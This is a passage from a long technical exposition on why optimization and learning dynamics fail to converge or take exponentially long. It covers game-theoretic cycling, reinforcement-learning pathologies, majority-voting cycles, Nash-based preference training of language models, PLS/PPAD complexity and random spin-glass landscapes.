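Another remedy is to leave the search unchanged and report its average position. Under gradient flow starting at a distance of 1 from the centre, the average after time T is at most 2/T from the centre. But with simultaneous steps of 0.1, the average is 0.26 from the centre after 100 steps and 1.4 after 1,000, because the spiral grows faster than the averaging can cancel it. Averaging is safer when the players choose probabilities, which can't grow without limit. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) notes that guarantees about averages can hold even when play from day to day is periodic or chaotic. For example, someone who plays rock, paper and scissors in strict rotation plays each a third of the time, which is the ideal average, but is easy to beat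 because each move is predictable.

Milionis and colleagues also list optimistic and extragradient methods among those proven to converge in zero-sum games. In the games they discuss, each player chooses probabilities over a finite list of actions, so each player's loss is linear in its own probabilities. When losses are curved, a game being zero-sum is not enough to guarantee that these methods converge.

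### Letcher's games

*On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (Letcher, 2020) proves that no algorithm meeting two modest requirements can converge in every well-behaved game. First, the algorithm must stop only at critical points, where every player's gradient with respect to its own numbers is zero. Second, if its settings suit the game, it must avoid *strict maxima* from almost every start. At a strict maximum, every player is at a local peak of its own loss. Letcher calls an algorithm that meets both requirements "reasonable".

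The proof consists of a game whose only critical point is a strict maximum. The players minimise

L₁ = x⁶/6 − x²/2 + xy + B and L₂ = y⁶/6 − y²/2 − xy − B, where B = ¼ [y⁴/(1 + x²) − x⁴/(1 + y²)]

The terms that link the players, xy and B, appear in the two losses with opposite signs, so the interaction is zero-sum. Both losses are analytic and go to infinity in every direction. A single continuous objective that does this must have a lowest point. Each of these losses has one too, but the two players' gradients need not both be zero there. They are both zero only at the origin, where the terms −x²/2 and −y²/2 put both players at a local maximum.

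An algorithm can therefore do only four things in this game:

1. It runs off to infinity, and both losses become infinite.
2. It converges to the strict maximum.
3. It converges to a point that is not critical, where some player could still improve by following its gradient.
4. It cycles.

A reasonable algorithm can only do the first or the fourth. Letcher ran existing methods 1,000 times with a learning rate of 0.01, and every run cycled.

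Adding a good solution to the game doesn't necessarily help. For the second theorem, Letcher changes the losses inside a tiny disc around the origin so that the origin becomes a strict minimum, without changing the motion outside the disc. Letcher chooses the disc's size only after a reasonable algorithm and a distribution of starting points are fixed, and can make it small enough that the search cycles or diverges with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The theorem does not show that basins are this small in games not built for the purpose.

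The third theorem concerns a fully zero-sum game in which one player minimises

L = xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4

and the other minimises −L. Letcher proved that a whole list of methods almost surely cycle in this game when their learning rates are small enough. The list includes simultaneous, alternating, extragradient and optimistic steps, as well as methods in which each player anticipates how its opponent will learn.

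Under gradient flow, x changes at the rate x − y − x³ and y at the rate x + y − y³, so x² + y² changes at the rate 2(x² + y² − x⁴ − y⁴). This rate is positive when the distance from the centre is between 0 and 1, and negative when it is above √2, so the players end up in the ring between distances 1 and √2. There the angle increases by at least half a radian per unit of time, so they circle for ever.

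Extragradient and optimistic steps fail here because the inward pull they add shrinks with the step size, while the outward push from the terms −x²/2 and y²/2 does not. Averaging does even worse. The ring contains only one closed orbit, and it looks the same after a quarter turn, so the average position over a lap is the origin, which is the strict maximum.

Letcher also concludes that no *measure of progress* can exist for a reasonable algorithm that stays bounded in these games. Such a measure would be a continuous quantity, bounded below, that falls at every step until the algorithm stops. Convergence proofs usually rely on one, so the usual method cannot work here.

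These are two-player games in which each player controls one number, designed to keep the search from converging. Letcher leaves open whether cycles arise in the high-dimensional games that practitioners care about, such as GANs, and suggests that minima with large basins may prevent them. Letcher also doubts that cycling is always a failure, because the other outcomes are worse.

### Nash equilibria that play cannot single out

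The games in Letcher's theorems have no satisfactory solution, or one that is almost impossible to find. But John Nash proved in 1950 that games with a finite list of actions always have a solution in at least one sense, an equilibrium, if players may randomise. People often defend this concept by arguing that players will eventually reach an equilibrium, and Milionis and colleagues set out to test that claim for every possible rule of play at once. In their setting, a rule takes the players' current probabilities and determines how those probabilities change next. The rule must be continuous and may use neither chance nor memory.

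Milionis and colleagues define convergence using *chain recurrence*. A point is chain recurrent if play that starts there can return to it with the help of arbitrarily small jumps, as if someone were manipulating the rounding errors to make the players believe they are on a cycle. Every fixed point and every cycle is chain recurrent, and all play eventually approaches the set of such points. Under their definition, a rule converges to the equilibria if its chain recurrent points are exactly the Nash equilibria.

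They proved that for some games no rule does this. Their example is a two-player game in which each player has three actions and the equilibria form a closed loop of six straight sides in the four-dimensional space of strategies. If every point flowed to the loop, the rule would continuously pull a solid space with no holes onto a ring. That is impossible without tearing the space, just as a drumhead can't be pulled onto its rim without tearing. So there must be starting points that don't flow to the loop.

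A rule that moves the players straight towards one chosen equilibrium reaches an equilibrium from every start, even in this game, but it fails the definition because it makes players leave all the other equilibria. A rule that instead slows to a halt at every equilibrium also fails. Small jumps can carry play along the loop, and play can then drift back across the middle, which makes points that are not equilibria chain recurrent. The theorem means that no continuous rule can have every equilibrium as a resting place and no other recurrent points, but players of this game can still find an equilibrium.

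Games with a continuous loop of equilibria are exceptional. For any *nondegenerate* game, Milionis and colleagues construct a rule that meets their definition by moving towards one equilibrium at a speed that falls to zero at every equilibrium. Using the rule requires already knowing an equilibrium, and computing one is believed to be hard in general. The impossibility also extends to approximate equilibria. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and each player may earn up to about 0.09 less than its best reply would, the impossibility holds for a set of games with positive volume, so it does not depend on exact payoff values.

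A rule that uses chance can escape these theorems, and in many games it does well. A *pure* equilibrium is one in which nobody randomises. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that no simple rule finds a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, a later paper by Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), considers games with a pure equilibrium in which players are never indifferent between their actions and greatly outnumber the actions available to each. It shows that the share of these games in which best replies can fail to lead to every pure equilibrium shrinks exponentially with the number of players.

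Almost all of these games have cycles of best replies, but there is nearly always a path out of them to an equilibrium. Players can find it if each one switches to a best reply with some fixed probability and otherwise repeats their last action. The players then don't all move together, and they eventually take a path that leads to an equilibrium. Johnston and colleagues don't say how long this takes.

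### Reinforcement learning with approximate values

A single learner can also contain two processes that disrupt each other. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Many methods repeatedly estimate the *value* of each state, which is the total reward expected from that state onward if the program follows its current *policy*, or rule for choosing actions. After each round of estimates, they change the policy to pick the actions with the highest estimates. With a separate estimate for every state, standard methods of this kind converge to the best policy under reasonable conditions. Large problems have too many states for that, so several states must share the same adjustable numbers.

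*Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) gives an example small enough to follow by hand. From state A, the program can go left through B and D, where it collects −1 and then 1, or right through C and E, where it collects −1 and then 3. Going right is better, with a total of 2 rather than 0. But B and E share one estimate, and C and D share another.

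1. Suppose that the policy goes left. It visits B, whose true value is 0, and D, whose true value is 1. Because of the sharing, C also gets an estimate of 1. From A, going right now looks better than going left, by 1 to 0, so the policy switches.
2. The policy goes right and visits C, with a value of 2, and E, with a value of 3. Now B gets an estimate of 3. Going left looks better, by 3 to 2, and the policy switches back.

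Both sets of estimates are exact for the states the program visits, but the errors in the states it doesn't visit determine the next policy. Swapping the two rewards on the left path, so that the reward is 1 at B and −1 at D, causes a different failure. B's estimate is then always one higher than C's, so the program settles permanently on going left, the worse choice.

In the first version, a policy that goes right with probability ρ produces estimates of 3ρ for B and 1 + ρ for C. These are equal at ρ = ½, but a policy that always takes the higher estimate can't stay there. Daniela de Farias and Benjamin Van Roy proved in 2000 that such methods may have no fixed point, but that one must exist if the policy varies continuously with the estimates. Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche recount both results in *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2022).

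A fixed point can exist without the search ever reaching it. Suppose the program uses *softmax*, a smooth rule with a number called the temperature. The higher the temperature, the less the policy responds to differences between estimates. In the example, ρ = ½ is a fixed point at every temperature. But if the program fully re-estimates the values after each change of policy, a small deviation from ½ changes sign every round and its size is multiplied by 1/(2 × temperature), so it shrinks to zero only if the temperature is above ½. At the fixed point, the program earns 1 on average, half what it would earn by always going right.

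Zhang and colleagues find a similar trade-off in the known convergence proofs for SARSA, a standard learning method. The proofs that SARSA settles on one point require a policy that responds so weakly to the estimates that it must be close to random.

Without that restriction, SARSA may oscillate, but its weights can't grow without limit. Gordon proved this in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* for a version that keeps its policy fixed within each episode and whose estimates are linear in the adjustable weights. For any one policy, the updates pull the weights towards a particular point. The weights keep moving because the policy, and therefore the point, keeps changing. There are only finitely many policies, so all the points lie within a bounded region, and the weights must approach a bounded region too. Gordon admits that the bound is too loose to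 give much reason to believe the estimates are useful.

The weights can even converge while the policy doesn't. In Young and Sutton's first example, suppose that the program moves its estimates by ever smaller steps towards the rewards it collects. Both shared estimates approach 1.5, so a chart of the weights would suggest that learning had finished, but the policy keeps flipping between left and right. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this *chattering* and warns that the policies involved need not be good.

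Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Does DQN Learn?*, ran DQN, a method that estimates values with a neural network, on randomly generated problems with ten states and ten actions. More than half of the runs ended with a worse policy than they had started with. This rate may not carry over to the video games that made DQN famous, because random problems lack their structure. But the paper's theory suggests a deeper cause than poor tuning. In a simplified version with two states, the method could represent the true values exactly and started near the best policy. Of three runs from the same start, one found the best policy, one settled on a worse policy, and one oscillated between two worse policies.

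*Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (Mehta and Meyn, 2026) shows that Q-learning, the method on which DQN builds, stays bounded and has at least one solution if its exploration depends on its current estimates in a suitably smooth way. If it explores in a fixed way instead, there may be no solution or several, even with a single adjustable number. Even with the smooth exploration that keeps Q-learning bounded, the solution may not be unique. In one example, the true values can be represented exactly, but the equations that Q-learning solves have two solutions. Of ten runs from the same starting point, nine went to one solution and one went to the other.

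### Majority cycles

When the objectives belong to people, the trouble can start before any search begins, because the group may have no consistent ranking to optimise. The Marquis de Condorcet recognised this more than 200 years ago. Suppose that three voters rank the options a, b and c as follows:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | a | b |

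Voters 1 and 3 prefer a to b, voters 1 and 2 prefer b to c, and voters 2 and 3 prefer c to a, so every option loses to another by two votes to one. A committee that starts at a and adopts any change with majority support goes to c, then b, then back to a. No score could represent the majority's preferences, since a would need a higher score than b, b than c, and c than a. *Statistical mechanics of voting* treats such cycles as dynamical systems to make precise the common description of voting outcomes as "chaotic".

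Majority votes can also cycle through far more than three options. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, studied majority votes on policies with several dimensions, such as the sizes of two budgets, where each voter prefers policies closer to a personal ideal. Unless some policy exists that no majority would replace, the cycles cover the entire space, and a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other.

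Put three voters at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, and start at its centre. Reflecting the current policy across the line between two voters leaves it equally far from both, so a point just short of the reflection is slightly better for both of them, and they vote for it. Three such votes have this effect:

| Policy after | Votes in favour | Distance from voter A | From voter B | From voter C |
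|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Vote 1 | A and B | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Vote 2 | A and C | 0.58 | 1.53 | 1.15 |
| Vote 3 | B and C | 2.08 | 1.53 | 1.15 |

In each vote, the winning pair gains too little to show in the table, and the third voter loses a lot. After three votes, the policy is at least twice as far from every voter as it was at the start. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to much more general preferences and noted that an agenda can lead to virtually any point, including points that everyone likes less than some alternative.

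The theorem is about which paths exist, and does not predict that a legislature will follow them. In the example, all three voters would prefer to return to the centre after the third vote, and someone has to choose the proposals carefully to lead them outwards. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) proves that an agenda setter who can respond to each vote as it happens always gets her favourite policy if there are finitely many policies, nobody is indifferent, and from every other policy she can find a change that she and a majority both prefer.

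### Training language models on pairwise preferences

Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of responses. The usual approach, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each response a score and assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. This model can't represent a cycle of preferences. If the three voters above judge responses a, b and c, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability ⅔. By symmetry, the best-fitting scores are all equal, so the model predicts a probability of ½ for every pair.

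*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses no scores. Two copies of the model play a game in which each produces a response and the preferred response wins. The aim is to find a policy (a probability for each possible response) that wins at least half the time on average against any rival. A classical theorem on zero-sum games guarantees that one exists. In the example, it gives each response a probability of ⅓. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that such a policy can always give the same response only if a majority prefers that response to every other, or is evenly split; otherwise it has to randomise. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) works out which other ways of turning preferences into payoffs keep this property.

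The equilibrium exists, but simple training circles it, much as in the xy game. Suppose the model continuously raises the probability of responses that do well against its current policy, in proportion to how well they do. In the three-way example, the product of the three probabilities then stays constant, so the policy can't reach the equilibrium, where the product is at its maximum of 1/27. With finite steps, the product falls and the policy spirals outwards.

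Averaging the policies over time would help in theory, but Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that using an average of many large models takes an enormous amount of storage and computation. Developers therefore need the final model itself to be close to equilibrium.

Most methods achieve this by adding a penalty for moving away from a reference model. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which applies the idea to image generators, writes the game as

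J(p₁, p₂) = (probability that p₁'s output beats p₂'s) − τ × KL(p₁, reference) + τ × KL(p₂, reference)

The first policy maximises J and the second minimises it. KL measures how far a policy's probabilities are from the reference model's, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty gives both players an inward pull that doesn't vanish as the steps get smaller, but it also moves the solution. Suppose people prefer response a to response b 60% of the time, and the reference model produces each half the time. Without the penalty, the equilibrium always produces a. With τ = 0.1, that falls to 73% of the time, and with τ = 0.01 it is above 99.9%.

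Chen and colleagues avoid this bias with an optimistic update and no penalty. They proved that the final policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game, and that after an initial phase its error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step. In their experiment on a three-way cycle, the error oscillates at first and then declines steadily. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of δ takes about log(1/δ) steps, compared with 1/δ or 1/δ² for earlier methods whose final policy converges.

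The proof by Chen and colleagues assumes that some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. This is a strong assumption for a language model, because a response that loses to every other by majority can't appear in any equilibrium, and most strings of words are hopeless answers to a given question. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Yang Cai and colleagues that the final policy can converge arbitrarily slowly under a broad class of methods, including the one Chen and colleagues use, even with two actions per player. This is compatible with the rate their proof guarantees, because that rate depends on the particular game, including the smallest probability in the equilibrium.

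These results assume that the preferences are known, but real training has to learn them by asking people about the responses it generates. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, proved that the standard iterative method may then accumulate losses that grow exponentially with 1/τ, because its policy updates alone may not explore enough. Halving the penalty would then roughly square the losses, so they would be largest for the small penalties that keep the bias low. They also proposed a method that explores deliberately, using a second policy as an adversary, and proved that it removes the exponential dependence.

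## Proofs about how long a search must take

Most of the convergence proofs so far concern where a search ends, not how long it takes. If there are finitely many candidates, a search that accepts only improvements must stop, because it never returns to a candidate it has left. But 100 yes-or-no choices give about 10³⁰ candidates, so a search that is certain to stop may still run longer than anyone can wait.

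Computer scientists study how the number of steps grows with the size n of the problem. They call the growth *polynomial* if it is no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³, and usually regard such problems as tractable. If the growth is exponential, such as 2ⁿ, the search soon takes too long to be practical as n increases.

### A path through every candidate

Suppose there are three switches and each move flips one of them. Let the eight settings have these heights:

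| Setting | 000 | 001 | 011 | 010 | 110 | 111 | 101 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the eight settings of three switches are ranked from worst (000) to best (100) so that each differs from the next in one switch. A search that starts at 000, changes one switch at a time and always takes the smallest improvement visits all eight. It can't get stuck before reaching 100, because every other setting is one switch away from a better one. Such orderings, called Gray codes, exist for any number of switches. With 100 switches, a search making a billion moves a second would need about 40 trillion years.

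A search that compares all the neighbours of its current candidate and moves to the lowest goes from 000 to 100 in one step. Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, point out that Victor Klee and George Minty's classic example of a path through every candidate is also easy for such a search. But they construct a landscape in which *every* improving path from a certain start is exponentially long, so no rule for choosing among improvements can avoid a long search from there.

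Their landscape is nevertheless easy for other methods. Its variables form a long chain, and a program can work along it, considering only four variables at a time. If it records the best result so far for each setting of those four, it finds the global optimum quickly. When the links between two-valued variables form a tree, improving paths themselves are short, with at most d(d + 1)/2 steps for d variables.

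### Local optima and the class PLS

In 1988 David Johnson, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis defined a class of problems called PLS, short for *polynomial local search*. A problem belongs to PLS if there is a quick way to compute any candidate's height and to find a better neighbour or confirm that there is none. The task is to find any local optimum, however poor, by any method, including one that doesn't move from neighbour to neighbour.

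In the Max-Cut problem, we divide the points of a network into two groups so that the links between the groups have the largest possible total weight. The standard local search, FLIP, moves one point at a time to the other group whenever this increases that total. If the weights are whole numbers, each move gains at least 1, so the number of moves can't exceed the total weight of all the links. If every weight is 1, this limit is the number of links. But a weight of 10³⁰ takes only 31 digits to write down, so the limit can be enormous even when the network has a short description.

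The difficulty appears abruptly as the network gets denser. According to Kaznatcheev and Volgering, all improving paths are short if each point has at most three links. With four links per point, there are networks and starting points from which every improving path is exponentially long. With five, the problem is PLS-complete.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be quickly translated into it. A fast method for one complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most researchers doubt that such a method exists for PLS, but nobody has proved that it doesn't, so completeness is only conditional evidence that a problem is hard.

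The proofs that some search paths are long don't depend on such an assumption, but they apply only to searches that follow those paths. For example, in linear programming, which optimises a linear objective under linear constraints, the simplex method can take exponentially many steps from corner to corner, but other methods solve every linear program in polynomial time.

### Fixed points and the class PPAD

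When players pursue different objectives, there may be no single quantity for the search to reduce. A solution is then often guaranteed by Brouwer's theorem, according to which any continuous map of a solid square into itself leaves at least one point where it was. Nash used a theorem of this kind to prove that equilibria exist, but it gives no quick way to find one.

Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD for such problems in 1994. Its defining problem concerns a network of 2ⁿ points joined by arrows, where each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. Point 1 has an arrow out and none in, and the task is to find any other point where a line starts or ends. Such a point must exist, because the line from point 1 cannot run for ever or join up with itself. A search can follow that line to its end, but it may pass through exponentially many points, and there is no height to show whether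 the end is near.

Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even with two players, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in PPAD. Theorists believe neither PLS nor PPAD contains the other.

### Where gradient descent stops

The search for a point where gradient descent stops belongs to both PPAD and PLS. In *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020) considered two stopping rules on a bounded region. One accepts a point if the next step would lower the objective by at most some small ε, which makes the task a local search. The other accepts a point if the next step would move it by at most ε, which makes the task a search for a fixed point. They proved that both tasks are complete for PPAD ∩ PLS, the class of problems that belong to both, and are therefore equally hard. This holds even with only two adjustable numbers,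 although the task is easy with one.

Someone with a fast method for this task could take one complete problem from PPAD and one from PLS and always solve at least one of them, though they couldn't choose which. This is because the combined task "solve either of these" belongs to PPAD ∩ PLS. Researchers who think both classes are hard therefore expect their intersection to be hard too. This also follows from a cryptographic assumption about how well one can scramble a program to hide how it works.

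The theorem, however, applies only to searches that need extreme precision. With a step size of 1/L, where L bounds the curvature, each step lowers the objective by at least |∇f|²/(2L). If L = 1 and the search starts at most 1 above the lowest value, it will find a gradient shorter than ε within 2/ε² steps. This bound is 20,000 steps for ε = 0.01 but 2 × 10²⁰ for ε = 10⁻¹⁰, and each further digit of precision multiplies it by 100. The task is hard only when the number of digits required grows with the size of the problem, and most applications need far fewer. Fearnley and colleagues also note that convex objectives are easy even at such precision.

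A search can stop at a point that is not a minimum, and requiring it to find a local minimum makes the problem harder. No polynomial-time method can find a local minimum in general unless P = NP, where NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers can be verified quickly. Even checking whether a given point is a local minimum is hard in general.

Min-max problems, in which one player chooses x to minimise f(x, y) and another chooses y to maximise it, are hard at ordinary precision. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proves that finding a point where neither player's gradient offers a noticeable improvement is at least as hard as any problem in PPAD. Earlier proofs required each player's permitted choices to depend on the other's. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni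 and colleagues, 2026) proves, without unproved assumptions about complexity classes, that a method that learns about f only by querying its values and gradients at chosen points may need exponentially many queries as the dimension grows, however much it computes between them. For a single objective, about 1/ε² queries are enough. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves PPAD-hardness even when f is a sum of terms like those in the xy game, with each variable in at most three terms. But if f is concave in y, so that the maximising player faces no false peaks, polynomially many queries are enough.

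### Learning an equilibrium

Players may take a long time to reach an equilibrium, but they must be able to work out each step. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) ask in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* whether any learning rule has steps that are quick to compute and converges to an equilibrium from every starting point in every game. Nobody has found one. The impossibility theorem of Milionis and colleagues doesn't rule one out, because it relies on exceptional games and a stricter definition of convergence.

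The rule that moves players straight towards one chosen equilibrium converges, but if its steps were quick to compute, P would equal PPAD. Extending a single step gives a line that passes through the equilibrium, and Biggar and colleagues prove that finding the equilibria on a given line takes only polynomial time. Computing one step would therefore be enough to find an equilibrium quickly.

They also construct a rule that cuts the space of strategies into slices and leads to a different equilibrium in each. A step from a random point heads straight for the equilibrium if the game has only one, but almost never heads exactly for any of them if there are several, because the rule has to blend the directions of neighbouring slices. A quick way to compute the step would therefore give a quick way to tell whether a game has more than one equilibrium, which is an NP-hard question. NP would then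 equal RP, meaning that methods using random choices could quickly answer every question in NP.

Their most general result covers rules with a measure of progress that, like Letcher's, falls at every step. If both the steps and the measure were quick to compute, finding an equilibrium would be a local search problem, and all of PPAD would lie inside PLS, which theorists consider unlikely.

This leaves open the possibility of a rule whose steps can be computed quickly, even though its progress can't be measured quickly. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that such a rule would also imply P = PPAD, but they say this may be difficult to prove because the rule might need exponentially many steps. Being able to compute each step quickly therefore doesn't contradict the hardness of finding an equilibrium.

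In the usual kind of proof, one would compute the rule's steps at a few points and use them to find an equilibrium. This approach provably fails if P ≠ PPAD. An adversary can answer every query with a tiny step of a well-known rule, which the questioner could have computed alone, and afterwards construct a convergent rule that matches all the answers.

### Hard landscapes in evolution

Biologists describe evolution as a search for genotypes with higher *fitness*, or reproductive success, so what we have called valleys are peaks in their terms. They have long worried that a population may get stuck on a low peak. Kaznatcheev argues in *Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution* that on some landscapes a population can't reach even a low peak in a feasible time.

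One of his landscapes has a single peak, and the population always moves to the fittest genotype one mutation away. With six *loci*, or positions that can mutate, the peak is only two mutations from the start, but the population takes 14 steps to reach it. With two more loci, the path is more than twice as long. The population first completes the old path, and then the two new loci change. This change makes the original settings of the other loci the best ones, so the population has to return to them. With 120 loci, the path takes 2⁶¹ − 2 steps. At one step per second, that is about five times the age of the universe.

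A better choice of mutations would avoid that detour, but some landscapes have no shortcut. In the popular NK model, each locus's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and the states of K other loci. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) proved that finding a local peak in this model is PLS-complete when K is at least 2. From some genotypes, every path of improving mutations is exponentially long. If PLS is as hard as researchers believe, even an evolutionary process that could cross valleys would fail to reach a peak quickly on some of these landscapes.

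Hard landscapes would explain how organisms can keep improving in an unchanging environment. The main evidence comes from a long-running laboratory experiment with the bacterium *E. coli*. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* reports that a power law, which has no upper limit, fitted the bacteria's fitness over 50,000 generations much better than a curve with a ceiling. This agrees with Kaznatcheev's result that on hard landscapes the advantage of the best available mutation must shrink as a power law rather than exponentially.

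But a power law is weak evidence for a hard landscape. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes a simple model in which lineages compete and beneficial mutations help less as fitness rises, and that model also produces a power law. Fitness can also keep improving on an easy landscape. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (2024) notes that if each locus has a best state regardless of the others, a climb takes at most one step per locus. A bacterium has millions of loci, so 50,000 generations may be too few to reach the peak.

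Evidence from single genes is no stronger. Researchers tested 207 single mutations of a yeast gene for transfer RNA and found two that were significantly fitter than the natural version. Among 981 mutations of another yeast gene, they found none. Kaznatcheev treats the first gene as a candidate for a hard landscape. But a fitter neighbour shows only that the gene is not at a peak under laboratory conditions, which could have many causes besides a hard landscape. The choice of fitness measure can also change how mutants rank and whether mutations seem to interact, as Fink and Manhart (2026) found in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*.

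In *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026), Srivastava, Bank and colleagues conclude that nobody knows whether hard landscapes exist in nature, and they consider the models behind them gross oversimplifications of evolution. They also describe the measured landscape of a metabolic enzyme, which has many peaks but also has improving paths to the high ones from a very large share of genotypes. This suggests that evolution could reach the high peaks in that landscape, although the paths may be long and a population may not take them.

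### Adding noise to the worst case

Exponentially long paths often depend on finely balanced numbers. In Max-Cut, the total weight limits the total gain, so a very long path must consist mostly of moves with tiny gains. *Smoothed complexity of local Max-Cut and binary Max-CSP* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows that adding a little random noise to every weight makes long runs of such moves very unlikely. The resulting bound on the number of FLIP moves grows only slightly faster than a polynomial.

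*Improving the smoothed complexity of FLIP for max cut problems* (2018) proves a polynomial bound that grows as n^7.83 when every pair of points has a link. For a thousand points the bound is about 3 × 10²³, so the theorem rules out exponential growth but does not guarantee that a particular search will be quick.

*Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut* (2023) shows that, even with noise, the number of moves in a local search can grow faster than any polynomial if up to three points may change groups in one move. This limits Minsky's remedy of changing which candidates count as neighbours, because larger moves can get a search out of some poor local optima but can also allow much longer sequences of improving moves.

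## Solvable models of random high-dimensional landscapes

Adding noise to a worst-case problem makes it more typical. Physicists go further and generate the entire landscape at random, then study how a search behaves in almost all such landscapes.

This question has a precise answer when the number of coordinates, N, is large. A hundred tosses of a fair coin can easily give 42% heads, but a million tosses almost always give between 49.8% and 50.2%. Similarly, the depth of the lowest valley and the speed of descent, both measured per coordinate, are nearly the same in every large random landscape. *High-Dimensional Non-Convex Landscapes and Gradient Descent Dynamics* (Bonnaire, Ghio and colleagues, 2023) explains how physicists use this regularity to calculate the course of a search.

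### The spherical p-spin model

These models began as descriptions of *spin glasses*, disordered alloys whose odd magnetic behaviour experimenters noticed in the early 1970s. Each atom acts as a small magnet, or spin. Some pairs of spins have lower energy when they point the same way and others when they point opposite ways, and usually no arrangement gives every pair its lower energy. *Geometry of spherical spin glasses* (Subag, 2026) treats the models more generally, as standard examples of smooth random functions in high dimensions.

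The *spherical p-spin model* has N coordinates s₁, …, s_N whose squares add up to N, so the candidates form a sphere. For p = 3, the objective is

H(s) = (1/N) × Σ J_ijk s_i s_j s_k

The sum runs over all triples of coordinates, and the coefficients J_ijk are independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. For other values of p, each term multiplies p coordinates and the factor in front is N^(−(p−1)/2). The "height" is H/N, the objective per coordinate. At a random point the height is typically about 1/√N in size, so a random start in a large model is very close to height zero.

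The *overlap* of two points is the average product of their matching coordinates. It is 1 if the points coincide and 0 if they lie at right angles. If two points have overlap q, the correlation between their heights is q^p. With p = 3, an overlap of ½ gives a correlation of ⅛.

Physicists also study *mixed* models, which add together terms with different values of p. According to Subag, a classical theorem shows that these models include essentially every bell-curve landscape on the sphere in which the correlation between two points depends only on their overlap, through the same function in every dimension.

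### Counting critical points

The Kac–Rice formula gives the average number of critical points of such a landscape, even though nobody can list them. The idea is easiest to see for the zeros of a function f of one variable. Around each zero, f is between −ε and ε on an interval of length about 2ε/|f′|, where f′ is the slope. Multiplying that length by |f′|/(2ε) gives 1, so adding up the results for all such intervals counts the zeros.

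For critical points, the gradient takes the place of f, and the product of the curvatures takes the place of the slope. Bonnaire and colleagues carry out the calculation in three steps:

1. All points on the sphere are statistically alike, so it is enough to study one point and multiply by the area of the sphere.
2. At that point, the gradient is independent of the height and the curvatures. The chance that it is almost zero follows from the bell curve.
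3. The average product of the curvatures, ignoring its sign, follows from the theory of large random matrices.

*Random Matrices and complexity of Spin Glasses* (Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý, 2010) proved that the average number of critical points grows like (p − 1)^(N/2). For p = 3 and N = 1,000, this is about 10¹⁵⁰.

The average number of critical points can be misleading if a few unusual landscapes have an enormous number of them. Bonnaire and colleagues report that mathematicians have ruled this out for the pure model, which has a single value of p. In that model, the typical number grows at the same exponential rate as the average.

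### How many critical points are minima

A critical point is a minimum only if all N curvatures are positive. The curvatures are eigenvalues of a random matrix, which repel each other and so spread out. This makes them less likely to all have the same sign than if each sign were an independent coin toss, in which case the chance of a minimum would be 2^(−N).

This effect already appears with two coordinates. A random symmetric 2 × 2 matrix has eigenvalues u ± √(v² + w²). In the standard random-matrix model, u, v and w are independent draws from the same bell curve centered on zero. Both eigenvalues are positive if the point (u, v, w) lies within 45° of the positive u axis. That cone contains 14.6% of all directions, so the chance is 14.6%, compared with 25% if the two signs were independent coin tosses. For large N, repulsion makes the chance that all the eigenvalues are positive shrink like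 e^(−cN²) for some positive constant c, much faster than 2^(−N).

That would make minima almost nonexistent if the curvatures had nothing to do with the height. In the p-spin model they do. The curvatures at a critical point follow a semicircle-shaped distribution, and lowering the height moves the whole semicircle towards positive values. For p = 3, the curvatures at height e range from −3e − 4.90 to −3e + 4.90:

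| Height | Range of curvatures | Share that are negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.9 to 4.9 | 50% |
| −0.5 | −3.4 to 6.4 | 31% |
| −1 | −1.9 to 7.9 | 14% |
| −1.5 | −0.4 to 9.4 | 1.4% |
| −1.633 | 0 to 9.8 | 0% |
| −1.657 | 0.07 to 9.87 | 0% |

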